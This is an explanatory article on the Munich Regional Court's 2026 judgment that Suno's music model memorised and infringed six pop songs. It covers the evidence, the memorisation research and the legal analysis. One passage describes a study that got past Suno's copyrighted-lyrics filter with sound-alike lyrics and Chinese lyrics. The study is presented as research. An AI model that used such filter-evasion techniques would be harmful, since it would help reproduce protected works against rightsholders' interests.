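# GEMA v Suno: the German ruling that an AI music company infringed copyright

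## What did the Munich court decide, and about what?

In *GEMA v Suno* (case 42 O 763/25), the Munich Regional Court I held on 31 July 2026 that Suno, a US company whose AI turns a typed request into a finished song, had infringed copyright in six well-known pop songs. The court found that Suno copied the songs to train its model, that the trained model still contained them, and that the service delivered recognisable versions of them to users. GEMA, the German music collecting society that brought the case, won on nearly every point. The ruling is a first-instance judgment, so Suno can appeal.

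The case concerned only six songs, but the ruling has broad implications. The judges treated a neural network as capable of holding a copy of a song, and they applied US law to training in the United States. GEMA wrote in its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, that no European court had previously ruled on AI training in the US.

### The parties and the service

A collecting society licenses and enforces rights for many authors, because a single composer can hardly negotiate with every broadcaster, club and website that uses a song. GEMA does this for more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany and, by its own count, for over two million rightsholders worldwide. Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, told the German broadcaster DW in *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026)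 that it matters who brings such a suit. Composers without a big name can join a collecting society, so licence money won this way could reach far more of them.

Suno is based in Massachusetts, and a funding round in June 2026 valued it at $5.4 billion, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). It released a beta version of its model in July 2023. The lawsuit concerns versions v3.5 and v4 of the music generator.

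Anyone who registers can use the generator. The user types a prompt, which can be a description of the music or a complete set of lyrics, picks a style and gives the piece a title. The user can also exclude styles, choose the singer's gender or upload a sample recording. Within seconds the system produces two audio tracks, known as outputs. The user can start playing a track while the file is still being generated, and can download the result as an audio or video file.

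Suno's free tier allows 10 tracks a day for non-commercial use. Subscribers get 500 tracks for $10 a month or 2,000 for $30 a month, and both plans allow commercial use. Over 10 million people had used Suno by May 2024, and the application had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024. DW puts current production at roughly 7 million songs a day.

GEMA objected to what Suno's generator contains and produces, whether or not users share the output. Suno also runs a kind of social network where users publish their tracks and listen to other people's, but the case did not cover it.

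### Six songs, and only the music in them

The oldest hits in the case are "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", which the disco group Boney M. made famous. "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" are by the 1980s band Alphaville. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless Through the Night") is a Schlager, a sentimental German pop song. Kristina Bach wrote it and Helene Fischer made it a hit. The sixth song is Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)", but the case covers only its refrain.

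The claim covered only the refrain because Lou Bega built the song on an older "Mambo No. 5" by Pérez Prado, whose successor had not signed anything for GEMA. The refrain loops a riff from a 1949 Prado recording under a newly written vocal line, the list of names. GEMA therefore asserted only the rights of the two men who wrote the refrain, and the court found the borrowed riff generic enough for the refrain to count as an independent work.

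GEMA sued over musical compositions, meaning their melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement. It made no claim over the lyrics or the recordings, which carry separate rights. The recordings in the court file served only to show what the compositions sound like. Leaving out the lyrics made the case simpler, because GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed the original lyrics into Suno to obtain their evidence, so finding those words in the output would have proved little. Finding the original music there would have proved more, because the prompts had specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement.

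Suno argued that none of the six pieces was original enough for copyright. Under EU law, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting free creative choices. A piece made from familiar elements can qualify if the author combined them creatively, but a stock rhythm or a very simple sequence of notes is free for anyone to use. The judges listened to the songs in court, read expert reports from both sides and found that all six were protected.

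"Rasputin" was probably the hardest of them. Part of its verse clearly resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", but the folk song has no refrain, and the court found the creativity in how the writers joined a folk-like verse to a new, bluesy refrain. For "Forever Young", Suno pointed to Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World", but the judges heard no borrowing that mattered for copyright. Arguing that songs of this kind lack originality was never a promising defence, and Suno's own expert had conceded some originality, often only a little, in parts of five of the six pieces.

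Suno also disputed GEMA's right to sue. To remove doubt about whether its ordinary contracts with songwriters cover AI, GEMA had the writers, or their heirs and agents, sign supplementary agreements between September 2024 and October 2025 that gave it the exclusive right to use the songs in AI systems. Suno challenged these agreements on many grounds, including standard-terms law and a dead composer's power of attorney, but the court rejected all of them.

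The only real gap was that the third co-writer of the two Alphaville songs never signed, so the other two writers could not transfer exclusive rights. But German law lets any co-author seek an injunction alone, and those two had authorised GEMA to do so. GEMA therefore sought an injunction covering all six pieces, but damages and revenue figures only for the four non-Alphaville pieces.

### The rights, and which of them Suno infringed

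Copyright is a bundle of exclusive rights, and the case turns on two of them.

The reproduction right is the right to make copies. Someone who copies a CD onto a laptop reproduces the songs on it, even if nobody plays the files. The right is in section 16 of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, the EU's main copyright directive of 2001. US law also has a reproduction right.

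Communication to the public, a right set out in Article 3 of the same directive, means transmitting a work to people who are not present where the transmission starts. A radio station does this when it broadcasts a song. One form of this right, called making available, covers services that let people access a work at a place and time of their choice. The standard example is a song in a streaming catalogue. The German statute lists several forms of communication to the public, but the list is not exhaustive, so a court can find infringement of the general right even when none of the listed forms applies.

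The Munich Regional Court I examined each stage of Suno's operation separately:

| What Suno did | Where | Right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded and copied the songs to train its model | United States | Reproduction, under US law | Infringement |
| Stored a model whose parameters contain the songs | Germany | Reproduction | Infringement |
| Offered users the music generator built on that model | Germany | Communication to the public | Infringement |
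| Generated tracks in which the songs are recognisable | Germany | Reproduction and communication to the public | Infringement |
| Offered the generator and its outputs, seen as an on-demand service | Germany | Making available | Claim dismissed |

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model generates. The second finding therefore means that those numbers contain the songs, which computer scientists call memorisation. This is the most contested of the five findings, and most of the others depend on it. For example, if the model did not contain the songs, offering the model could hardly communicate them to anyone.

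The court rejected the claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public, because the evidence was insufficient. GEMA had entered the same prompt repeatedly for each song, 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos", but submitted only one output per song, the one that showed the infringement most clearly. GEMA said it had obtained other infringing versions of the six songs, but Suno disputed this and GEMA did not submit them. The court reasoned that a user who may need up to 176 attempts cannot access the song at a time of her choosing.

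The defeat made little difference to GEMA, because it had pleaded the general right of communication to the public as a fallback and on that basis obtained the ban it wanted. Suno has to pay the full costs of the proceedings.

### From warning letter to judgment

The case took about eighteen months.

- **17 January 2025:** GEMA's lawyers send Suno a warning letter, the usual first step in a German copyright dispute. It lists the works and links to the audio files that GEMA objects to.
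- **21 January 2025:** GEMA files its claim in Munich, four days later. By its own account it had asked Suno repeatedly to take a licence and had received no response.
- **21 October 2025:** GEMA extends the claim to the training in the United States.
- **9 March 2026:** The court holds its hearing, plays all the originals and all the disputed outputs aloud, and questions a witness about who composed "Daddy Cool".
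- **31 July 2026:** The court gives judgment.

GEMA at first sued only over what happened in Germany. In October 2025 it extended the case to conduct abroad. Suno objected to the late addition, but the judges allowed it because it would avoid a second trial over much the same facts. A few weeks after the extension, GEMA won a related case against OpenAI in the same court, over song lyrics.

The parties agreed on many of the facts, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). Suno accepted that the six songs were in its training data and that it had taken them from YouTube. It also did not deny that its system had produced the tracks GEMA put before the court. It disputed that those tracks proved anything about the contents of the model, that it was responsible for them, and that a Munich court could judge what it did in America.

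### How the press reported it

The judgment concerns certain songs, and Suno may still offer a generator that does not infringe their copyright. Most news reports got the outcome right but slightly misstated this scope. The most accurate headline may have been from the German broadcaster n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), or "AI music company Suno may no longer use certain songs".

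The Reuters report carried by Claims Journal led with the infringement and the order to disclose revenue. It quoted GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, who spoke of a "verdict of global significance", and added that Suno disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal. The trade site Music Business Worldwide, in *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, relied on Reuters and noted that this was a first-instance decision. Euronews used a stronger headline on 5 August 2026, *'Stolen intellectual property'*, quoting Holzmüller. The court found copyright infringement and the unlawful circumvention of a download barrier, not theft.

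DW prepared its article the day before the ruling and then updated it, and parts of it don't match the case the court decided. Its list of songs that GEMA used for its demonstrations includes Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady", which is not one of the six works. It also quotes Senftleben as saying that the suit is new because GEMA "does not focus on the AI training stage". That fits GEMA's original claim, but by the time of the judgment the training in the United States was a large part of the case.

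*German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) appeared on 7 September in The Freelance, the newsletter of the London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists. Mike Holderness gives a good short account for working authors, and his list of four infringements, taken from the law firm Bird & Bird, matches the four in the table above. But his opening line overstates the ruling when it says the court found that "when an “AI” ingests music it infringes copyright". The judges did not hold that about AI training in general. They observed that not every model memorises its training data, and they accepted that European law can permit copying to prepare a training set. Holderness also writes that the court ordered Suno to stop making the songs available. That is reasonable in everyday English, but in copyright law "making available" refers to a specific claim, the only one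 GEMA lost.

The German music site laut.de was more cautious on the day of the ruling. In *KI-Urteil* (2026), it called the decision an important signal and an interim victory, but warned readers against declaring a revolution in AI copyright too soon.

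## How was it shown that Suno's model had memorised the songs?

The evidence was indirect, as nobody had found the songs by inspecting Suno's model itself. GEMA entered the lyrics of six songs into the generator without describing any melody, and it produced recognisable versions of the original melodies. Suno admitted that it had trained on these songs. The Munich court concluded that the model's parameters had retained the songs. That conclusion is probably right, but GEMA's test was rough, and the court appointed no independent expert to examine the model.

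### How the generator works

Suno trained its model on millions of complete recordings, because short excerpts do not show how a piece develops over several minutes. It also collected information such as titles, genres and lyrics from public websites and attached it to the recordings, so the training data linked the words of a song to its music.

A neural network calculates with numbers, so the music must first be converted into numbers. Software cuts the audio into slices of 10 to 50 milliseconds and turns each slice into a token, a numerical code for properties such as loudness, timbre and whether anyone is singing. A three-minute song yields between 3,600 and 18,000 slices. The conversion drops fine detail by design, so nobody could rebuild the exact recording from the tokens. The tokens still preserve the tune, which the system needs in order to learn to produce tunes.

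The model's parameters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them little by little, through billions of calculations, until the model's predictions fit the training data. The finished model contains no audio files, and the court accepted this.

The finished system combines a transformer with a diffusion model. A transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, predicts which token should come next. It gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

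$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The diffusion model learns to estimate the artificial noise that Suno has added to recordings. To generate music, it estimates the noise in its input, subtracts part of that noise and repeats the process until hardly any is left.

Both networks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Chance enters afterwards, when the system picks the next token. Suppose one token has a probability of 70% and another 20%. The system usually picks the likelier one but sometimes picks the other, and every later prediction builds on that choice. Over thousands of tokens, two runs of the same prompt can drift into quite different songs. (Diffusion systems usually also start from random noise, which adds more variation.)

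### GEMA's test

GEMA's staff and lawyers used versions v3.5 and v4 of the generator. For each song, they entered the same prompt twice, giving the complete original lyrics, the title and a musical style. Each time, the generator produced two tracks.

| Song | Style entered | Prompts | Tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
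| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |

That makes 338 prompts and 676 tracks, of which GEMA filed six, one for each song.

Suno said that GEMA had provoked the result with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The Munich Regional Court I called this "simply false". GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but 3,441 of them were unrelated to the six songs. Some may have been for the three Modern Talking hits that appear next to the six songs in GEMA's *Sound files & Leadsheets*, a page of audio samples and sheet music.

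The court also explained why repeating a prompt does not steer the model. Each new run uses the same input and parameters, so the probabilities stay the same, and the user only gets more outputs. A provocative prompt would add hints that change the probabilities. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes the prompts as short, though they contained complete song lyrics. The court called them simple because they gave no musical instructions beyond a genre.

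Brian McBrearty, a forensic musicologist who gives expert evidence in music copyright cases, questioned the test in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions* (2026). He pointed out that a user can describe a melody without naming a note, for example by asking for a narrow range and phrases that end early. A user could also approach a known song step by step by feeding one output into the next. McBrearty wrote a day after the ruling, before the written judgment was public, and did not claim that GEMA had done this. The judgment resolves most of his concern, because the prompt "Latino Pop" doesn't describe the melody of "Mambo No. 5" and GEMA entered identical prompts.

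His complaint about selection is harder to answer. GEMA chose the six tracks that showed the infringement most clearly, so we can learn from them how close Suno's outputs can get to the originals, but very little about how close they usually are. A researcher would have scored all 676 tracks. She would also have run a control, such as new lyrics with the same syllable count and stresses, to see what the model does with words it has never processed.

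### How close the outputs came

The legal test is whether creative elements of the original are recognisable in the output. The court took it from *Mio*, a 2025 ruling on furniture by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Even a small part counts if it expresses the author's own creative choices, and the overall impression is not decisive. For music, the elements must be recognisable to an average listener. The judges counted themselves as average listeners, but they also compared the notes on paper.

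This test depends on the earlier finding that the songs were original, because the court had to know which elements were creative before it could look for them in the outputs. In "Atemlos", it pointed to the melody, which keeps intensifying and then, unusually, rises further after the chorus. "Big in Japan" builds up in three steps from verse to chorus. "Mambo No. 5" gets its character from a deliberately monotonous list over two alternating bass notes.

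Suno's output closely matched "Forever Young". The original melody keeps moving down in thirds, an interval such as the one from E to C, and this pattern holds the whole song together. The verse ends on A instead of the expected G, which the court called a "melodic question mark". Suno's output has the same pattern and the same ending. Its first verse melody differs from the original by one auxiliary note, a brief ornament beside a main note. In the chorus, the court found only one melodic difference, where the original drops to A and the output stays on C.

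Suno's output doubles the beat of "Forever Young", so the original sounds calmer. The output also replaces a few chords and leaves out the trumpet solo at the end. A listener who knows the song would probably take the output for a faster cover version.

"Daddy Cool" is a looser match. In the original, a choir answers short vocal phrases, and the output keeps this exchange with the same rhythm, but the answers use partly different notes. The bass riff is simpler, and the string parts resemble the original only in their general character. One chord in the chorus changes from C minor to C major. The court also treated this song separately, saying it had no doubt about the other five and then adding that the creative elements of "Daddy Cool" were recognisable too.

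"Rasputin" arguably belongs with "Daddy Cool". The judges conceded that the output's chorus has a different melody, which they compared to a second, lower voice under the original. Most of the original accompaniment is also missing. The judges thought the song was still recognisable, partly because the rhythm was identical.

McBrearty studied the sheet music GEMA published for "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan". He found that Suno's versions had the same phrase shapes on the same words as the originals, bar after bar, and wrote that he would not have dismissed such a similarity if both composers had been human. He considered many of the individual musical gestures common, but not a long series of them in the same order. Where Suno's chords differ from the original, they tend to be more conventional, which suggested to him that the model falls back on general musical habits.

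GEMA had argued that the model contained the songs completely and unchanged. McBrearty's observation weakens that claim more than it weakens the court's finding. The outputs do not support the claim, and the court did not adopt it. The judges only had to find that the model had kept a recognisable part of each composition, and a model can retain a tune well even if it retains the chords badly.

### From the outputs to the parameters

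The parties disagreed about what memorisation is. Suno described it as a state in which parts of the network specialise in recognising a training example, and argued that outputs that merely resemble a song do not prove that the song is in the model. The court distinguished information from content, and said that a model memorises a work when its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, in addition to patterns and correlations. For example, the frequent use of synthesizers in 1980s ballads is a pattern, while the pairing of a particular line of lyrics with a particular run of notes is content.

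To decide whether content was there, the court compared input, output and training data. If the training data are known, it held, a match between a training song and an output shows memorisation, provided that the prompt was simple and the output complex enough. The same court had set out this method in its November 2025 judgment against OpenAI, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). (LG München I is the court's German abbreviation.)

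The method works by elimination. If the melody did not come from the prompt, from chance or from general musical knowledge, it must have come from what the model retained of the song.

Chance is easy to rule out as an explanation for the matches, and Suno never argued for it. If a tune has 40 notes and three notes are equally plausible at each point, the odds of producing the same tune by accident are one in $3^{40}$, or about one in 12 billion billion. Even if up to three notes can be wrong, the odds are only about one in 150 trillion.

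The judges made a slip when they ruled out chance. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), chance cannot explain the reproduction of the *Liedtexte* (lyrics), but GEMA had typed in the lyrics itself, and the case was about the music. PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the OpenAI judgment, contains almost the same sentence, which makes sense there because that case concerned lyrics. The judges probably reused the wording. The slip barely weakens their reasoning, since the same sentence relies on the length and complexity of the generated music.

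General musical knowledge is a more serious rival explanation. McBrearty argued that these are simple songs made of common material, and that a session musician who has never heard the original can still get the riffs right. Pop melodies are certainly more constrained than three equally likely choices per note would imply. If convention alone gave the right note two times out of three, the odds of an accidental match with up to three wrong notes would be about one in 7,600. The chance of at least one such match would then be 0.3% among GEMA's 24 tracks of "Forever Young" and 4.5% among its 352 tracks of "Atemlos". These probabilities are invented, but they show that repeated attempts can matter for a single conventional song, though they cannot explain matches for all six songs.

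The example of the session musician also proves less than McBrearty suggests. If she can play a riff from a song she has never heard, she has picked it up from other people who played it. A model could likewise learn "Daddy Cool" from cover versions. It would then have memorised the composition without being trained on the original recording, and GEMA sued only over compositions.

### Did the lyrics dictate the tune?

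Suno's best reply was that GEMA, by entering the original lyrics, had supplied more of the music than it admitted. Suno argued that the syllables, stresses and cadence of lyrics necessarily shape the rhythm and melody, so the original lyrics limited the model's options until it had to produce something like the original tune.

The judges accepted a small part of this argument. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, so words do influence how long notes last and where they sit in a bar. But words do not determine the pitch, key, chords or tempo. The same text can become a slow ballad or a fast dance song, and hymn writers have set the same words to different tunes for centuries. The syllables cannot explain why the verse in Suno's version of "Forever Young" matched the original in pitch almost note for note.

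Suno's argument is stronger for "Rasputin". The melody of the chorus differs, and the court relied heavily on the identical rhythm, which lyrics constrain more than any other part of a song.

Suno also gave the court an explanation that rather helped GEMA. It said that training data can contain several versions of one work, which strengthens the link the model learns between the work's title, genre or lyrics and its musical properties. If a user enters such information, especially if it is rare in the rest of the data, the output will tend to have similar musical properties. Suno meant this as an account of statistical learning, but it also describes fairly well how a model memorises a song and reproduces it when given the lyrics.

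### What the research adds

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model had memorised some of its training text by extracting it word for word. The court cited their study as the starting point, but for music it relied above all on a study of Suno itself. In *Bob's Confetti* (2025), Roh, Novack and colleagues tried to get past Suno's filter for copyrighted lyrics by rewriting the words of well-known songs so that they sounded similar but meant something else. The title comes from their version of Eminem's "Lose Yourself", in which "mom's spaghetti" became "Bob's confetti".

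The researchers entered such sound-alike lyrics for 11 songs, with three versions of each. An AI system based on GPT-4o then compared the outputs with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. As controls, the researchers generated six tracks from random words and eight from paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the sound. Their comparison gave these average scores:

| Lyrics entered | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony |
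|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Sound-alikes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Roh and colleagues concluded that the sound of the lyrics triggers the model to reproduce the memorised song. They reported an average similarity of 91% across all songs, but their song-by-song melody scores average about 0.74, ranging from 0.93 for PSY's "Gentleman" to 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso". "Espresso", "Let It Be" and "Lose Yourself" scored below the average for paraphrases, so the effect seems real for some songs and doubtful for others.

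The controls also do not fully answer Suno's objection. Sound-alike lyrics keep the syllables and stresses of the original, while the paraphrases change both these and the sound. The experiment therefore cannot fully distinguish recalling a song from following the metre of the words. However, metre should mainly affect rhythm, and it is hard to see how it could produce the same pitches.

A smaller experiment in the study was closer to what GEMA did. Suno's filter rejected original English lyrics but let Chinese ones through, so the researchers entered the original words of two Cantonese songs. The outputs scored 0.99 and 0.90 for melody. The researchers also tested YuE, an openly available song generator, with the original lyrics of six English songs. Five scored between 0.85 and 0.95 for melody, but the sixth, "Lose Yourself", scored 0.40.

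The researchers then asked 15 people to rate how similar YuE's outputs were to the originals on a scale from 1 to 5, ignoring the words. With the original lyrics, the median rating was about 2.9 for English songs and 3.7 for Mandarin ones. With reworded lyrics, it was between 1.6 and 1.8. So people also heard the resemblance, though they found it moderate for the English songs.

The study supports the claim that a commercial music model, and Suno's in particular, can return a known song in response to its words. The court read it as evidence that Suno's model is particularly vulnerable, which goes somewhat too far. The study's scores never compare Suno and YuE on the same lyrics. For "Lose Yourself" and "Let It Be", for example, Suno received sound-alike lyrics and YuE received the original words. The scores for original lyrics on Suno cover only two songs, and the researchers could not see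 Suno's training data.

Suno said that its lyric filter reliably blocks copyrighted texts, while GEMA said that no such filter existed when it sued in January 2025. A filter only stops certain prompts and doesn't change the model's parameters. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a more sophisticated method that steers a model away from memorised content while it generates sound, also without changing the parameters. Such methods can make copies rarer, but they don't remove what the model has memorised.

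Newer research mostly supports the court's general premise. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) treats it as established that original lyrics can trigger the replication of a song, but says the mechanism inside the models is still unknown. However, few developers measure memorisation at all, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Among the major releases, YuE is an exception.

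Memorisation can also be rare. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reports an audit of a model that generates stems, the separate instrumental or vocal parts of a track. The audit searched the training set for matches to each generated stem, then checked the closest ones by listening. The prompts reproduced the training conditions exactly, which should make memorised material most likely to appear. The audit found only one copy whose rightsholders the system had not already named in its records. It did not count copies with named rightsholders as failures, so this figure is not a full memorisation rate, but it is a reason not to assume that every music model behaves like Suno's.

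### One hit in 4 prompts, or in 176

McBrearty ended by objecting that he would not need 176 attempts, or even four, to reproduce something he had memorised.

Suno's system makes thousands of partly random choices per track, so it can give every original note of a song a high probability and still rarely reproduce the whole song. In a simplified example, a melody has 50 decisive notes. If the model gives each original note a probability of 96%, all 50 come out right in about one track out of 8. At 89%, this happens only about once in 340 tracks. These rates are close to the actual results of one match among the 8 tracks for "Mambo No. 5" and one among the 352 for "Atemlos".

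The court held that memorisation does not depend on whether a prompt always produces the same output, because the core of the model is deterministic and the variation comes from the later choice of tokens. This explains why a memorised song may not appear every time, but determinism alone doesn't prove that the model memorised a song.

Users would be much more likely to get some songs than others. Someone who enters a prompt ten times has a 94% chance of getting the song at least once if it appears in one of every 4 attempts, but less than a 6% chance if it appears in one of every 176.

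Nobody knows how often the model reproduces each song. If GEMA obtained further infringing versions, as it claimed, the total was more than one per song. GEMA also used two versions of the model, which may differ. Even if exactly one track infringed "Mambo No. 5", eight tracks are far too few to estimate the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53% per track. For "Atemlos" the interval is 0.007% to 1.6%. It is reasonable to think that the model reproduces some songs more easily than others, but the figures 4 and 176 do not measure by how much.

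### Could the model hold the songs at all?

Suno also argued that its model's parameters were mathematically too small to store even 1% of the training data. It questioned why, if the model did contain a small selection, that selection would be these six songs.

The 1% figure does not help Suno much. If the training set contained 2 million recordings, 1% would be 20,000 recordings. The six songs would make up 0.0003% of the set, so a model could store them and still be thousands of times below Suno's limit. The court made the same point without numbers, saying that GEMA had never claimed that the model contained everything and that the only relevant question was whether it contained these six works.

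A composition also takes up much less space than a recording. Three minutes of uncompressed CD-quality sound take up about 30 megabytes, while the melody and chords of a pop song fit into a few kilobytes, about a ten-thousandth of that. The court expressly did not rely on the idea that Suno's model is a giant music archive, though Suno's argument against that idea is a good one.

The judges did not require GEMA to explain why the model had memorised these songs, but they mentioned repetition in the training data as a likely reason. Researchers suspect that models mainly memorise material that appears many times in that data. All six songs are old or recent hits, and YouTube has many live versions, remixes and covers of such songs. Because GEMA chose famous works, it probably chose the ones the model was most likely to reproduce.

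The result does not show that Suno's model memorised its whole training set. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* reports that audio diffusion models memorise more when the training set is smaller, which gives some reason to expect that a model trained on millions of recordings retains little of a song that appears only once. The same test may produce no evidence of memorisation for a songwriter who has uploaded one obscure song.

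### The missing expert

Suno asked the court to appoint an expert to determine whether the model stored or memorised the six songs. The court refused, partly because whether parameters can be a copy is a question of law for judges to decide. An expert could have shown that the model is not a database and that its outputs are not exact copies, but the court had not assumed otherwise. Suno had also not properly addressed the studies that GEMA submitted or offered a plausible alternative explanation for the outputs, and its own technical report contained no facts to support one.

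The court also refused to appoint experts on originality and recognisability. Those refusals are easier to defend, because both sides had filed reports by music experts and the legal test is what listeners hear. An expert may even be a poor judge of that, because she notices differences that an average listener would miss.

Suno argued that the lyrics and general statistical patterns, rather than memorisation, had led the model to the tunes. The court found this implausible, mostly for good musical reasons. But judges have no everyday experience of the inside of a neural network, and an expert could have tested Suno's claim about how the model behaves.

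An expert could have run such a test without much difficulty by repeating GEMA's prompts, counting how many outputs matched the songs, and then entering new lyrics with the same metre. She could also have measured the probability the model assigned to each note. The judges mentioned that researchers use such measurements because a model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to memorised material.

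Researchers can also distinguish a copied tune from one that uses common musical patterns. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) compares each generated melody with the closest and second-closest melodies in the training set. If the output is very close to one song and far from all others, the model probably copied that song, but if it is about equally close to many songs, it is probably conventional. This comparison would have directly answered McBrearty's main objection.

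The refusal is still easier to accept because Suno was better placed than GEMA to run these tests. GEMA could only type prompts into a website. Suno had the parameters, the training data and the engineers, so it could have shown the court what its model does with unfamiliar lyrics, or how a model trained without the six songs responds to GEMA's prompts. GEMA argued that Suno had to explain the outputs because everything that produced them had happened inside Suno's system.

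## Is a song memorised in a model a copy in law?

The Munich Regional Court I held that Suno's model is a reproduction of the six songs under German law, even while nobody is using it, because its parameters retain the songs and users can make them audible. Storing the model in Germany therefore infringes copyright by itself, and blocking every output that sounds like "Daddy Cool" would not change that.

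Lawyers had argued for years about whether a song memorised in a model is legally a copy. Verfassungsblog (2025), a German blog on constitutional law, still treated the question as open in July 2025, because models do not store works as a hard drive does but can return exact training content when prompted. The court's answer is convincing for a song that the model reproduces fairly easily, but it is harder to say how it would apply to one that the model almost never reproduces.

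### The test

EU law defines reproduction in broad terms. Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies "by any means and in any form". The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, defines reproduction more concretely as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. It repeated this definition in the 2024 case *Manhattan Bridge*. A printed score makes a work perceptible directly, while a CD does so indirectly because the listener needs a player.

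GEMA needed to show a physical fixation of the work and a way to perceive it. Suno stores the model's parameters as data on edge servers in Germany, which are placed close to users so that the service responds faster. Since the court had already found that the model had memorised the songs, it concluded that these data physically embody them. Because the servers are in Germany, the copies fall under German copyright law even though Suno trained the model in the United States.

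Perceptibility was easier to establish. An ordinary user with a screen and an internet connection can type a simple prompt and hear the song. In *Copydan*, a case about memory cards in mobile phones, the CJEU had already accepted that a chip can hold a copy even though nobody can hear what is stored on it without a device.

The Munich judges added, though the case did not require it, that a copy exists even if only an expert with full access to the parameters could extract the work. The public may have no access to a work that is hard to extract, but public access matters for the right of communication to the public and does not affect whether a copy exists.

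The court also relied on older cases to show how much a copy may differ from the original. Digitising a printed book is reproduction, and so is shrinking a photograph to a thumbnail. It also does not matter how long the copy lasts.

The court said it was enough that the model can generate probable sequences of tokens in which the songs are recognisable, but it was referring to songs that Suno had used as training data. A model that happened to generate a tune it had never processed would not contain a copy of it. This limit matters because copyright allows two people to write the same melody independently.

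### MP3 and JPEG files

The judges used two familiar file formats to explain how a set of numbers can be a copy of a work.

MP3 is a form of lossy compression that discards sounds people can hardly hear, such as a quiet tone next to a loud one of similar pitch. At a common setting of 128 kilobits per second, an MP3 keeps about one eleventh of the data on the CD. Nobody can rebuild the original data from the file, but storing a song as an MP3 is still reproduction, as the court noted with reference to *Copydan*. Suno therefore cannot rely merely on the fact that its system discards detail.

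The JPEG comparison addresses a different problem, that nobody can point to where "Rasputin" is stored in the model. A progressive JPEG stores a picture in several passes, starting with a coarse version of the whole image and then adding finer detail. The data for a face are therefore scattered through the file, and no single byte shows the face. The court reasoned similarly that the individual parameters need not be protected by copyright, as long as the model as a whole contains the song.

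Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, describe the main difference between language models and the technologies in these comparisons in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). A language model's parameters store statistical relationships rather than information in a familiar database format, and those relationships guide a process of generation that in practice often involves chance. An MP3 player plays the same song every time, whereas GEMA entered its prompt for "Atemlos" 176 times and filed one track.

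A model also differs from an MP3 file because it uses the same parameters for all the music it generates. Deleting an MP3 file deletes the one song it holds, but Suno cannot simply remove the part of its model that belongs to Lou Bega. Even in a progressive JPEG, the scattered data all belong to one picture. Another difference is that a listener can play an MP3 without first typing in the complete lyrics.

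Most of these differences probably do not matter under the German test, which asks whether something fixes the work and makes it perceptible. It does not ask whether the owner can delete the work separately. The role of chance is a better objection, though Suno adds the chance after the network has done its calculations. It could switch the randomness off, and the same prompt would then give the same track every time, with no change to the parameters. (That track would not necessarily be the original song.)

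The MP3 comparison also favours GEMA too much in one respect. An MP3 preserves a recording, including the singer's voice and the sound of the drums, while Suno's outputs matched the compositions, with some of the chords changed. A closer comparison is a lead sheet, which gives the melody and chord symbols and leaves the rest to the performers. But a lead sheet is also a copy of a composition, so the court could have used this comparison and reached the same result.

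### Is a raised probability a stored work?

Suno's best argument was that its model only makes certain outputs more likely. It said that a copy requires a stable, addressable storage state. On a hard drive, for example, the system records where each file is, so a computer can find it and read it. Suno said its model has nothing like this. It argued that the parameters hold statistical and mathematical findings about the training data, that nobody can identify any part of them as the song, and that there is no "parameter player" that could play it.

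The court answered that the parameters are stable and that anyone with full access to them can get the same results again, whatever other users type. It also said that nobody needs a parameter player, because users only have to perceive the song or part of it, not the individual parameters, and Suno's own generator lets them do that. The judges considered the probability of an output relevant only to the factual question of whether the model had memorised the work.

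Suno also relied on a phrase in section 16 of the German Copyright Act about devices for the repeatable playback of sounds and images. The court rejected this argument because legislators had added the phrase in 1965 to widen the reproduction right, making clear that records, tapes and films count as copies. The EU directive also doesn't require such a device.

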